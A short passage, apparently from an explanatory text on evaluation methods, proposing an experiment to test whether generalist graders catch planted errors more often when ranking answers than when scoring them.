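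Scoring would not help these graders notice the mistake either. To test whether the choice between ranking and scoring matters, researchers could plant errors that specialists usually find and generalists usually miss, then randomly assign members of each group to rank or score the answers. Ranking would have an advantage if generalists who ranked the answers put the correct one first more often than generalists who scored them.
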